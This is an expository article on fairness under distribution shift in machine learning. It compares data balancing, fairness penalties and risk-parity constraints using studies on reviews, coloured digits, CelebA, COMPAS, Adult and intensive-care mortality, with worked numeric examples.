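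They fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on jointly balanced reviews. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on reviews with equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful labels, because the original labels were very uneven. Joint balancing reduced the equalized-odds gap from 54.2 points to 6.0 and made accuracy nearly equal in the two populations. But it also reduced accuracy on the training distribution from 65.8% to 57.4%.

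Schrouff and colleagues take this as a sign that balancing doesn't lead to an optimal model here. The comparison is not conclusive, because the 65.8% comes from a population where the suffix helps to predict the label. Without that correlation, the jointly balanced model was more accurate, by 58.3% to 55.8%. Later runs with a penalty provide stronger evidence. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the original data were more accurate on all the test populations than models trained on balanced data.

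The problem with balancing in this task is that it changes the relation between the text and the group. For example, suppose half of all reviews are clearly written and half carry suffix A, independently of each other. The suffix indicates a hidden factor that also affects the votes, so the probability that a review is helpful is:

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear review | 90% | 50% |
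| Unclear review | 50% | 10% |

Of the reviews with suffix A, 70% are helpful, compared with 30% of those with suffix B. Balancing gives each helpful A review a weight of 0.71 and each unhelpful one a weight of 1.67. Most of the helpful A reviews are clear, so reducing their weight lowers the share of clear reviews with suffix A from 50% to 40%. For suffix B, the share rises to 60%. Clarity and the suffix were independent before balancing but are now correlated.

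Neither condition holds in the balanced data. Among helpful reviews, 64% of those with suffix A are clear, compared with 83% of those with suffix B, so clarity depends on the group even when the label is known. The suffix also helps predict whether a clear review is helpful, since 79% of clear reviews with suffix A are now helpful, compared with 70% of those with suffix B.

### Why balancing does not delete an arrow

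Balancing the review data removes the suffix's relation to votes but creates one with clarity. Researchers often think of balancing as deleting the arrows behind an unwanted correlation in a causal graph and changing nothing else. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In the review example, deleting the arrow from the hidden factor to the suffix would make the suffix pure noise, with no relation to votes or clarity.

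Schrouff and colleagues prove that balanced data can lack the independences that deleting the arrows would produce. They also simulated a simplified version of the causal graph for the reviews. After balancing, they found no significant dependence between the label and the group (p = 0.34), but strong evidence of dependence between the features and the group (p < 0.0001). For the coloured digits, balancing does have the same effect as deleting an arrow. The digit's shape depends on the colour only through the label, so once balancing makes the colour independent of the label, the colour is also independent of the shape.

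The same issue affects the choice of family. In the review example, a rule that predicts "helpful" for clear reviews has an error rate of 30%. If the hidden factor stopped affecting the suffix, the error rate would stay at 30%, because the reviews' clarity and votes would not change. But if a team simulated this change by resampling its reviews, keeping $P(x\mid y,z)$ fixed as the definition of correlation shift requires, the error rate would fall to 26% on the balanced data and to 22% if the correlation reversed.

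The rule is therefore risk-invariant under changes to the causal link to the suffix, but not under the correlation shifts defined earlier. These two kinds of change are the same in an anti-causal task like the coloured digits, but in a causal task, a team has to decide which kind it expects before it can test for risk invariance.

### Choosing a penalty

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* starts from a stress test in which an analyst alters an irrelevant part of the input, such as the gender of a sentence's subject, and checks whether the prediction changes. A counterfactually invariant model's predictions would never change. For most data, though, nobody can observe the altered input, such as the X-ray a woman would have had if she were a man. The paper therefore derives statistical properties that any counterfactually invariant model must have and that a training penalty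 can enforce.

These properties depend on the causal structure. In an anti-causal task such as the X-ray task, $x^*$ is independent of the group given the label, so a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy separation.

In a causal task like the reviews, the features and a hidden factor both affect the label, and the hidden factor also affects the group. The features and the group are then independent overall, so the model must satisfy independence. But the features and the group become dependent once the label is known. If an unclear review still received helpful votes, the hidden factor probably favoured it, which makes suffix A more likely. A separation penalty would therefore discourage the model from using clarity.

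Even in causal tasks, the right criterion is separation instead of independence if the label and the group are correlated because both affect which cases enter the dataset, as when a website displays only some of its reviews. In all these structures, the right criterion is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, so a model can satisfy it and still fail the stress test.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extend this analysis to counterfactual fairness, which is counterfactual invariance to a personal attribute such as race. They assume that the correlation between label and group is purely spurious, and find that a different criterion is equivalent to counterfactual fairness in each of three situations:

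| Source of the correlation | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Race affects whether the police record a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Independence |
| Selection by label and group | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have laboratory tests | Separation |
| Selection by inputs and group | A bank has data only on people who chose to use it | Calibration |

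Calibration here means that a given prediction corresponds to the same probability of the label in every group. Anthis and Veitch also prove that, under selection by inputs and group, the counterfactually fair model that performs best on the biased data has the lowest risk of any model on the population without selection. The same is true under selection by label and group if the label is equally common in both populations. Optimality on one specific population is a stronger claim than minimax optimality for anyone who will use the model there. But Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that the counterfactual can be unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether a Black defendant would have grown up in the same neighbourhood if he had been white.

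### Combining balancing with a penalty

A penalty that is right for the original data can become harmful after balancing. In the original review data, clarity is independent of the suffix, so a model can make full use of clarity and still satisfy independence. In the balanced data, clear reviews are more common with suffix B, so an independence penalty would push the model to ignore clarity or to use the suffix to offset the difference.

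Schrouff and colleagues tested this on the Amazon reviews with an MMD penalty that compared predictions between the two suffix groups. Medium and strong penalties made accuracy nearly constant as the correlation varied when the model was trained on the original data, but medium penalties made accuracy less even when it was trained on the balanced data. They therefore recommend using the penalty without balancing in causal tasks of this kind. On the pneumonia data, however, this type of penalty needed the weights.

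According to the theory, separation holds for $x^*$ on the coloured digits both before and after balancing, so a separation penalty should neither help nor hurt a network trained on balanced data. In the experiment, the penalty made little difference at any strength.

### A second shortcut and an entangled colour

For the third causal structure, Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross to the coloured digits, at the top left or top right. The cross was on one side for 20% of the low digits and 90% of the high ones, so its position gave the network a second shortcut. They balanced the data by colour and label but not by the position of the cross, as a team would if it had recorded only one of the two shortcuts. When neither colour nor the cross's position was correlated with the label, the network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 64.7%.

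The first condition fails here, because the cross carries information about the label that is not in $x^*$. A separation penalty with respect to colour made the results worse. Accuracy remained steady on the balanced training distribution but was low on the uncorrelated images, and accuracy for the worst group fell to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the penalised network relied entirely on the cross. They suggest methods that account for several attributes at once, which requires a team to have recorded those attributes.

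The fourth structure has an entangled feature. The label $y$ and the group $z$ are independent, but the noise has one colour if at least one of them is 1 and another colour if both are 0. Suppose a model sees only the colour, and the four combinations of label and group are equally common. If the model sees the colour for "both 0", the label must be 0. The other colour appears in three of the four combinations, two of which have the label 1, so the best prediction is a 2/3 probability that the label is 1.

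This model violates separation even though the data are perfectly balanced. For cases with label 0, it predicts 0 in group 0 and 2/3 in group 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it would therefore misclassify all the label-0 cases in group 1 and none of those in group 0. Its error rate would rise under a correlation shift that put more of the label-0 cases in group 1.

The network in the experiment also received the digit as input, and it reached 90.3% accuracy on the balanced data. On test images where the colour depended only on the group, its accuracy was 67.2% overall and zero in the worst group. We would expect this if the network had learned to treat the "both 0" colour as proof of a low digit, since it would then misclassify every high digit with that colour. If the four groups were the same size, accuracy in the other three averaged about 90%, as in training.

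These images are a harder test than the family of correlation shifts, because the appearance of each combination of label and group has changed. Here a separation penalty of medium strength did help. It brought the accuracies on the two distributions close together and greatly improved accuracy on the worst group. Balancing had removed the correlation between label and group, but colour still predicted the label, so training also needed a penalty to discourage the network from using it.

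### Blond hair in celebrity photographs

With real data, a team usually doesn't know which of these structures applies. Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer the structure of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, from how different remedies affected a network trained to recognise blond hair. Half of the people not labelled male were blond, compared with about 7% of those labelled male. They tested all four versions of the network on the same kind of balanced data.

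| Training method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 24.3 points |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 12.5 points |
| Balanced data, pre-trained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 11.1 points |
| Original data, separation penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.1 points |

The penalised network came closest to separation and had by far the lowest worst-group accuracy, at 14.6%. If separation holds, accuracy should be about the same for men and women with the same hair colour, so both genders with the worst group's hair colour should have accuracy near 14.6%. An overall accuracy of 81.3% is then possible only if that hair colour makes up no more than about 22% of the test images, so it must be blond. The network apparently missed around 85% of blond people of either gender. A network that classified nobody as blond would have an equalized-odds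 gap of zero and an accuracy of at least 78%, so the penalised network's near-zero gap is not evidence that it classifies hair colour well.

Balancing more than doubled the worst-group accuracy, but a gap of 12.5 points remained. The network may have learned poor features, but pre-training it on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, improved accuracy and barely changed the gap. The penalised network's steady accuracy and very poor worst-group performance resembled the digit experiment with the green cross, so Schrouff and colleagues concluded that a second confounder was likely.

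The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They found no strong correlation between blond hair and any other recorded attribute in the balanced data, though they note that many small correlations might add up or that the confounder might be unrecorded. The balanced test set had only 400 images, and the penalised network's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. Even without a second confounder, a penalty strong enough to overwhelm the training signal would produce a network that rarely predicts "blond".

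### Balancing in later experiments

More recent comparisons support balancing as a first step when one known attribute causes the problem. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, studied text classifiers that use the source of a document as a shortcut. For instance, a classifier might learn that notes with one hospital's abbreviations mention drug abuse more often. In the training data, 20% of the documents from one source and 80% of those from the other had a positive label. They reversed these proportions in the test data. The table gives worst-group accuracies for some of the 18 methods they tested.

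| Training method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death, from clinical notes | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 83% | 37% | 51% |
| Repeating rare cases | 87% | 47% | 58% |
| Discarding common cases | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% |
| MMD penalty | 85% | 38% | 51% |

The two forms of balancing had the highest average accuracies, and the next best method, LISA, also includes balanced sampling. Discarding data worked at least as well as repeating it. But even with balancing, the models that predicted death were wrong about the worst group more than half of the time. Tan and colleagues also found that choosing when to stop plain training did not fix it, even when they used the test population to choose.

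These experiments varied only one attribute, which had two values. Balancing a dataset with hundreds of rare diagnoses would leave very few usable cases, because the rarest combination limits how many a team can keep. Tan and colleagues consider removing correlations with continuous attributes, such as pollution levels, an open problem.

Some teams balance only group sizes, which addresses a different problem from the correlation between group and label. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of constant size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. For some attributes, the group's share had almost no effect. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether it was fine-tuned only on them or without them. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning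 data contained none of them.

Their explanation is that a group's share matters more when the model represents its members differently. They measure this by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose this distance between the groups' representations, within each label, is at most $\varepsilon$. For two versions of a model that share those representations but had different mixes of groups in fine-tuning, they prove that

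$$|\text{change in a group's accuracy}|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{change in overall accuracy}|.$$

If $\varepsilon=0$, the representation has the same distribution in both groups given the label, which is the second condition for balancing. Changing the mix can then affect a group's accuracy only as much as it affects overall accuracy.

Teams can use this to decide what to balance before collecting more data. In two large pre-trained X-ray models, the representations differed most between imaging views and procedures, and less between genders or ethnic groups. As Alloula and colleagues predicted, balancing by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by about three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. They warn against using such results to justify collecting less data on marginalised groups, since coarse categories such as white and non-white can hide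 differences among the people in each category.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that balanced sampling does not necessarily improve fairness over uniform sampling. It also found that methods that chose the weights to reduce unfairness or the worst group's loss did better than uniform sampling.

When balancing the training data fails to equalize risk, the failure can still help identify the cause of the inequality. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) examined a system that detects voice disorders and performed poorly for the youngest and oldest speakers. Disorders were not equally common at different ages, so the system might have learned to label young people as healthy and old people as disordered. Training with equal numbers of healthy and disordered voices in every group should have removed this shortcut, but it brought no significant improvement. Differences in prevalence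 between ages were therefore probably not a major cause of the errors.

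## An under-represented minority: when equal risk in training helps in deployment

Instead of balancing the training data, a team can leave them unchanged and require the model to have equal risk for every group in them. Maity and colleagues studied this option for the common problem of a training sample that under-represents one group. They asked whether the requirement improves overall performance in deployment, where that group makes up a larger share of the population. They see this as a purely statistical way to compare fairness criteria, since people often disagree about which one to enforce.

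### Risk profiles

Maity and colleagues summarise a model $h$ by its *risk profile*, the list of its group risks. With a majority and a minority, the profile is $(R_{\text{maj}}(h),R_{\text{min}}(h))$. Their main assumption is that every model has the same risk profile in training as in deployment, so its overall risk changes only if the group shares do. This holds for the mixtures defined earlier, because each group keeps its composition.

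If the majority makes up a share $\tilde\pi$ of the training sample, training with risk parity means solving

$$\min_h\;\tilde\pi R_{\text{maj}}(h)+(1-\tilde\pi)R_{\text{min}}(h)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad R_{\text{maj}}(h)=R_{\text{min}}(h).$$

Both the objective and the constraint are linear in the two risks, so we can picture each model as a point in a plane, with its group risks as coordinates. Models with risk parity lie on the diagonal. If a team can choose randomly between two models for each case, it can reach every point on the line between them, so the set of available points is convex.

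Plain training minimizes the average of the two coordinates weighted by the training shares, so its solution depends on those shares. Constrained training finds the lowest point on the diagonal, which doesn't depend on the training shares because a model with equal group risks has the same overall risk in any mixture.

### The deployment share at which the constraint starts to help

Suppose plain training gives a model with a risk of 10% for the majority and 30% for the minority, and the constrained model has a risk of 22% for both. The overall risks in deployment are:

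| Majority's share of the deployment population | 90% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 12% | 16% | 20% | 22% | 26% |
| Risk parity | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

The constraint raises the overall risk whenever the training majority makes up more than 40% of the deployment population, and lowers it below that share. Maity and colleagues' two-group theorem gives the threshold in general. If $c$ is the constrained model's risk, the constraint does harm when the majority's share in deployment is above

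$$\frac{R_{\text{min}}-c}{R_{\text{min}}-R_{\text{maj}}},$$

where $R_{\text{maj}}$ and $R_{\text{min}}$ are the plain model's risks. In the example this is $(30-22)/(30-10)=0.4$.

The threshold can't be higher than the majority's share of the training sample, because plain training gives the lowest risk on that sample's own mixture. So the constraint can't help if the minority is as rare in deployment as in training, and it may not help even if the minority is more common. In the example, the minority's risk falls by 8 points and the majority's rises by 12, so the constraint helps only if the minority makes up more than 60% of the deployment population. If the constrained risk were 18% instead, the minority's risk would fall by 12 points and the majority's would rise by 8, and the constraint would help once the minority's share passed 40%.

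A team might care about the minority's risk, or the worst-case risk over all mixtures, as well as overall risk. Where the majority makes up 90% of the population, the constraint nearly doubles the overall risk but cuts the other two from 30% to 22%.

If the team knows the group shares in deployment, it can do better by reweighting the sample to those shares and minimising the risk directly. With enough data, no constrained model can beat the result. Risk parity is more attractive when the shares are unknown. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, make a similar case for independence. If a model flags 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the share of the whole population it flags falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The share stays constant only if the model flags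 both groups equally often. Their training method uses this to give guarantees that hold for every mixture of the groups, though a constant share of flags doesn't imply a constant error rate.

### When the best model already has equal risk

The constraint does much better if the best model for the deployment population satisfies risk parity. Constrained training then matches that model's performance, however few minority members the sample contains, as long as there are enough to measure their risk. This is because every model with risk parity has the same overall risk in training as in deployment, so the best of them in training is also the best of them in deployment.

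This assumption is strong, and it usually fails when one group is harder to predict than the other. In the example above, the 22% model can't be the best for any population where the majority's share is above 40%, because the plain model beats it there. Maity and colleagues note that people who recommend more representative data to fix unequal accuracy implicitly make the same assumption.

Conditional risk parity (equal risk across subpopulations within each label) similarly gives a model the same risk under every correlation shift. So if label frequencies are the same in training and deployment, and the best deployment model satisfies the constraint, constrained training recovers that model. But if label frequencies differ, a constrained model's overall risk can change, and the best constrained model in training may not be the best one in deployment.

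### Missing positive examples

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied a sampling bias that changes the label's frequency. The training data are complete for an advantaged group A, but each positive example from a disadvantaged group B stays in the data only with probability $\beta$. Maity and colleagues use the same bias to show why the choice of constraint matters.

Suppose half of group B is sick, but only one in ten of its sick members appears in the training data. A model that calls everyone in group B healthy is wrong about 50% of the group in deployment but only 9% in training. Risk parity in training would therefore equalise overall risks that don't match those in deployment. The risk among the sick and the risk among the healthy stay the same, because the missing people are a random selection of the sick in group B, so conditional risk parity is the right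 constraint.

For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, half of them sick, and a test is right for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy in each group. The training data include everyone in group A and all 50 healthy people in group B, but only 5 of group B's 50 sick people.

In group B, following the test would produce 11 errors in the training data, while predicting that everyone is healthy would produce only 5. A plain model that takes each person's group as an input therefore follows the test in group A and predicts that everyone in group B is healthy. Its error rate in deployment is 20% for group A and 50% for group B, or 35% overall.

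Under conditional risk parity, the model must miss the same share of the sick and wrongly flag the same share of the healthy in both groups. Since the test is the only evidence, the model must apply the same rule to everyone. Following the test makes 31 errors in the training data and calling everyone healthy makes 55, so the constrained model follows the test. Its error rate in deployment is 20%, the lowest possible.

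If the test is right for only 60% of people, following it would make 62 errors in the training data, while calling everyone healthy would still make 55. The constrained model therefore calls everyone in both groups healthy.

| Error rate in deployment | Test right for 80% | Test right for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 35% | 45% |
| Conditional risk parity in training | 20% | 50% |
| Best possible | 20% | 40% |

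With the weaker test, the best deployment model still satisfies the constraint, since it follows the test for everyone. But imposing the constraint in training makes the model perform worse in deployment. Maity and colleagues give a geometric counterexample of this kind, using a triangle of risk profiles. They call it unsurprising in hindsight, because an assumption about the best deployment model doesn't limit how distorted the training data can be.

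Blum and Stangl worked out when the constraint succeeds. They assume that the best classifier flags the same share of both groups and that its errors are random and equally common in both. Let $\eta$ be its error rate and $r$ group B's share of the true population. Training with equalized odds, or with equal opportunity alone, recovers the best classifier if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big((1-\eta)\beta-\eta\big)>0.$$

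In words, the people whom the best classifier would flag must still include more positives than negatives in the combined training data for both groups. This condition holds with the 80% test, where 44 sick and 20 healthy people test positive, but fails with the 60% test, where 33 sick and 40 healthy people do. Because the constraint requires equal risk in the two groups, the complete data on group A can make up for the positives missing from group B's data. If group B is less than half of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, this works no matter how many of group B's positives are missing.

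Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that a more general version of this condition, which also allows for missing negatives and wrong labels, is necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to label noise that varies from person to person, up to a limit.

Other constraints do worse. Demographic parity, for example, rules out even a perfect classifier, because the missing positives make the label correlate with the group in the training data.

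Equalized odds fails if some of group B's positives are labelled negative in the data. A classifier that correctly flags these people appears to raise false alarms, but only in group B. Equal opportunity doesn't constrain false alarms, so it can still recover the best classifier under a similar condition. Reweighting group B's positives also corrects for missing positives alone or mislabelled positives alone, but Blum and Stangl give an example in which it fails because both biases occur together.

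### The condition for full recovery

Maity and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for full recovery under risk parity or conditional risk parity. It applies when the best deployment model satisfies the constraint, the set of risk profiles is convex, and the profiles are the same in training and deployment.

The training data differ from the deployment population in how common each combination of group and label is. Any part of this difference that doesn't change the risk of models satisfying the equal-risk constraint has no effect on which of them has the lowest training risk, however large that part is. The rest must be small enough that the best deployment model still has the lowest training risk among the models that satisfy the constraint.

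To write this in symbols, let the vectors $P^*$ and $\tilde P$ list the proportions of each combination in deployment and in training, and let $R^*$ be the best risk profile in deployment. Let $F$ be the space of profiles that satisfy the constraint, $F^\perp$ the vectors orthogonal to it, and $\Pi_F$ the projection onto it. Finally, let $N(R^*)$ contain every vector $d$ for which $d\cdot(R-R^*)\le 0$ for all achievable profiles $R$. Constrained training recovers $R^*$ if and only if

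$$\Pi_F(P^*-\tilde P)-P^*\;\in\;N(R^*)+F^\perp.$$

The vector $-P^*$ is in $N(R^*)$ because $R^*$ has the lowest risk in deployment. So the condition holds whenever the projection $\Pi_F(P^*-\tilde P)$ is zero.

For risk parity, the vectors list only the group shares, and the projection replaces each entry with the average of all entries. Both sets of shares add up to one, so the projection is always zero. For conditional risk parity, the projection averages entries within each label, and it is zero when each label is as common in deployment as in training.

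In the medical test example, the missing positives reduce the frequency of sickness from 50% to 35%, so the projection isn't zero. Training still recovers the best model if it is sufficiently better than the other models, which is true when the test is 80% accurate but not when it is 60% accurate.

### Simulations, court records and incomes

To test the theory, Maity and colleagues enforced equalized odds with the *reductions* method, which solves a series of weighted classification problems and returns a randomised classifier. They trained the plain model with the same method, but made the constraint so loose that it had no effect.

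In the simulations, each case had two numerical features, and both labels were equally common. In deployment, the four combinations of group and label each made up 25% of cases. In training, the minority's share of cases ranged from 2% to 50%, split evenly between the labels. The group mix could therefore differ between training and deployment, but the label frequencies did not, so the theory predicts full recovery.

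Across 100 runs, the constrained model's accuracy in deployment stayed almost constant as the minority shrank. It was consistently higher than the plain model's when the minority's share was below 50%, and the two were equal at 50%. At a share of 2%, the plain model misclassified all of the minority's negative cases, and its accuracy fell to about 75%. It did worst at a share of 10%, when there were enough minority cases to distort its decision boundary but too few for it to learn their pattern.

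When the minority made up 20% or less of the training data, the plain model could be more accurate than the constrained model on test data with the same group mix. In one run at 20%, the constrained model was 3% more accurate in deployment and 1% less accurate on test data with the training mix.

The real-data tests used two standard datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. Adult contains personal data such as age and working hours, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The deployment sets were subsamples of the test data with equal numbers from each group and the original label frequencies. On COMPAS, the groups were the four combinations of gender and race (white or non-white). The table shows average accuracies over 100 random splits.

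| Dataset | Test data | Equalized odds | Plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Equal group sizes | 65.2% | 63.4% |
| COMPAS | Same mix as training | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Adult | Equal group sizes | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Adult | Same mix as training | 84.3% | 84.7% |

The pattern matches the theory, but the gains are small, especially on the Adult dataset. Some loss on the training mix is expected, since a constraint can only exclude models. Similarly, Jones and colleagues proved limits which imply that removing useful group information from a model can be harmless only if the deployment population differs from the training population.

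### Comparison with a reweighted model

Maity and colleagues compared the constrained model only with an unconstrained model trained on data that under-represented the minority. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* argues that this kind of comparison can be misleading, because a constraint may help just by giving the minority more influence on training. It recommends comparing against a model trained on reweighted data, with the minority's weight set between its training share and its deployment share, because reweighting all the way to the deployment share makes the model depend heavily on a few people.

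One experiment illustrates the argument by training a model on 1,000 cases from the Adult data, with a penalty for violating demographic parity. Women made up 5% of the training data and half of the deployment population. Plain training gave 74.8% accuracy in deployment. Adding the penalty seemed to help, giving 76.2%, but reweighting without any penalty gave 77.5%.

There is reason to doubt that reversal. In another experiment from the same paper, with the same number of training cases but only 1% women, plain training reached 82.3% accuracy. The experiment that showed the reversal had a less severe mismatch, so it is hard to see why plain training was more than seven points less accurate there.

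The paper's main experiments found no apparent benefit from the demographic parity penalty. With 10% women in training, accuracy on Adult was 82.8% for plain training and 83.1% with reweighting, and adding the penalty to the reweighted model lowered it to 78.5%. On COMPAS, the penalty lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points. These results don't contradict Maity and colleagues, because demographic parity is a different constraint from equal risk. Men in the Adult data are almost three times as likely as women to have a high income, so an accurate model violates demographic parity and the theory doesn't predict recovery.

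A constraint can also fail when the populations differ in more than their group shares. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports a test of several methods that were trained on Californian data and then applied to eight US states. When the population changed, the reductions method was less fair than a plain classifier, apparently because its constraint had overfitted to California. Maity and colleagues' theory assumes that each group's risk is the same in training and deployment, which may not be true from one state to another.

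### How much harm does a small share do?

Before choosing a remedy, a team should check whether the minority's small share is the problem. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight prediction tasks. They then tested the models on data that still included the group and measured the gap in true positive rates between the groups.

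Even removing the group completely increased the gap significantly in only two tasks. The gap rose from 8 to 21 points for women in the Adult data and from 1 to 6 points for one gender in a set of chest X-rays. In another task, it shrank. Wrong labels widened the gap more. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, the gap grew significantly in four tasks. Relabelling all of them raised it to 55 points for women in the Adult data and 48 points on the X-rays.

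Blum and Stangl's model helps explain the difference. They point out that if the best classifier for group A is also the best for group B, a team can learn it from group A alone. Leaving out group B then does no harm, whereas leaving out or mislabelling only group B's positives teaches the classifier that members of group B are negative. Ceccon and colleagues also found that wrong labels did the most damage where the other features revealed a person's group, because a classifier needs that information to treat the groups differently.

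It is hard to tell in advance which groups would benefit from more data. Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations: that a group was rare in the pre-training data, that the pre-trained model did badly on it, and that its labels were very uneven. None consistently predicted whether a larger share of the fine-tuning data would help. Patients with support devices, for instance, made up less than 20% of a chest X-ray model's pre-training data, but increasing their share in fine-tuning did not reduce the model's loss on them.

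## Deaths in intensive care: when one group is harder to predict

More data from a group can't always close a gap in risk, because the available inputs may carry less information about that group's outcomes. This may be true in intensive care, where models that predict deaths from clinicians' notes make more errors for some ethnic groups than for others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that a team should find out where such a gap comes from before it constrains the model.

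### Bias, variance and noise

A trained model depends on which people happened to be in the training data, so Chen and colleagues average over all the training sets a team could have drawn. Under squared loss, the expected risk in group $z$ is then a sum of three parts:

$$\bar R_z=N_z+B_z+V_z .$$

The *noise* $N_z$ is the risk of the best possible prediction from the available inputs. If two patients have identical notes and only one dies, no model can be right about both. The *bias* $B_z$ is the average squared distance between that best prediction and the model's average prediction over training sets. A linear model might fit the pattern in younger patients but not in older ones. The *variance* $V_z$ measures how much the predictions of models trained on different training sets vary around their average, and it tends to be larger for small groups.

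The gap in risk between two groups is the sum of their gaps in noise, bias and variance. A more flexible model can reduce the bias, and more training cases can reduce the variance. The noise is fixed for a given set of inputs, but adding new inputs, such as laboratory results, can reduce it.

Under 0-1 loss, the three parts still add up to the error rate, but with weights that depend on the model. When most of the possible models would predict a patient's outcome wrongly, variance lowers the error rate, because a model that disagrees with the majority is right.

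Variance is the easiest part to estimate, since a team can retrain the model on different samples of its data. Separating bias from noise is much harder, so Chen and colleagues fit a curve of the form $\alpha n^{-\beta}+\delta$ to each group's risk as the number of training cases $n$ grows. The first term is the part of the risk that more data of the same kind would remove. The floor $\delta$ combines the noise with whatever bias would remain even with unlimited data.

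### Predicting deaths from clinical notes

Chen and colleagues used the records of 25,879 adults who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression predicted death in hospital from the frequencies of 10,000 words in the notes from the first 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.81. The groups were five self-reported ethnicities, which the model did not receive as an input.

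The average loss differed significantly between groups, and was highest for patients recorded as "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. To find where the differences were largest, Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the contents of the notes into 50 topics, then computed error rates for each. The table includes two of the topics with the largest differences.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
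|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 2,327 | 832 | 18,377 | 3,761 |
| Died in hospital | 14.2% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| Error rate, cancer topic | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 18.5% | 30.2% |
| Error rate, cardiac topic | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 20.4% |

Differences in mortality probably explain part of the overall gap. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong about 18.4% of the "Other" group and 10.3% of Hispanic patients, the groups with the highest and lowest loss. But mortality can't explain the whole gap, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates but had very different error rates. White patients were by far the largest group and did not have the lowest loss, so group size doesn't explain the ranking either.

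The error rates within topics are less certain than they look. The 583 Asian patients average about 12 per topic, and Chen and colleagues listed the topics where error rates varied most, which favours topics with differences that are large by chance.

As the training set grew, the loss fell in every group and seemed to approach a minimum. Some of the gaps between groups narrowed, so those gaps were partly due to variance. For cancer patients, however, Chen and colleagues estimated that more training data would not help. They recommend collecting other inputs, such as laboratory results and more detailed patient histories, but did not test whether these would narrow the gap.

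The other two datasets suggest different causes. In the Adult income data, a nearest-neighbour method estimated the noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so the available inputs seem to predict women's incomes better. Yet the model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men. That gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. It was widest among managers, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men, so finer job categories might help.

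One task was to predict a book reviewer's rating from the text of the review. The mean squared error was 0.36 for books by women, which made up only 18% of the reviews, and 0.22 for books by men. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same error for both groups, so Chen and colleagues suggest that more reviews of books by women could eliminate the gap. But both curves levelled off close to 0.001, which would mean that the text determines the rating almost exactly, so they were probably unreliable that far beyond the data.

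### What equal risk costs when noise differs

If two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal risk in both groups only if it has more bias or variance in the one that is easier to predict. Chen and colleagues prove this from the decomposition. They add that some methods equalize errors by replacing some predictions with random ones, which they consider ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

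Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, gives a lower bound on the cost. Let a hard-to-predict group make up a share $p$ of the population, and let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that any model can reach for it. Let $\varepsilon$ be the ratio of everyone else's risk to the hard group's risk, so that $\varepsilon=1$ means risk parity. Than proves that any model's overall risk $R$ satisfies

$$R\ge \varepsilon R^*\ \text{ if }\varepsilon\le 1,\qquad R\ge (1-p)\,\varepsilon R^*\ \text{ if }\varepsilon>1 .$$

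The proof is short. If the hard group's risk is $R_h$, everyone else's is $\varepsilon R_h$, and the overall risk is $R_h[p+(1-p)\varepsilon]$. Since $R_h$ is at least $R^*$, we get

$$R\ge R^*\,[\,p+(1-p)\,\varepsilon\,],$$

which is stronger than Than's bound and implies it.

Suppose a group that makes up 20% of patients has an irreducible error rate of 30%, while everyone else's is 5%. The best model has an overall error rate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

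| Ratio of the others' risk to the hard group's | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, hard group | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate, everyone else | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Lowest possible overall error rate | 10% | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| Than's bound | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |

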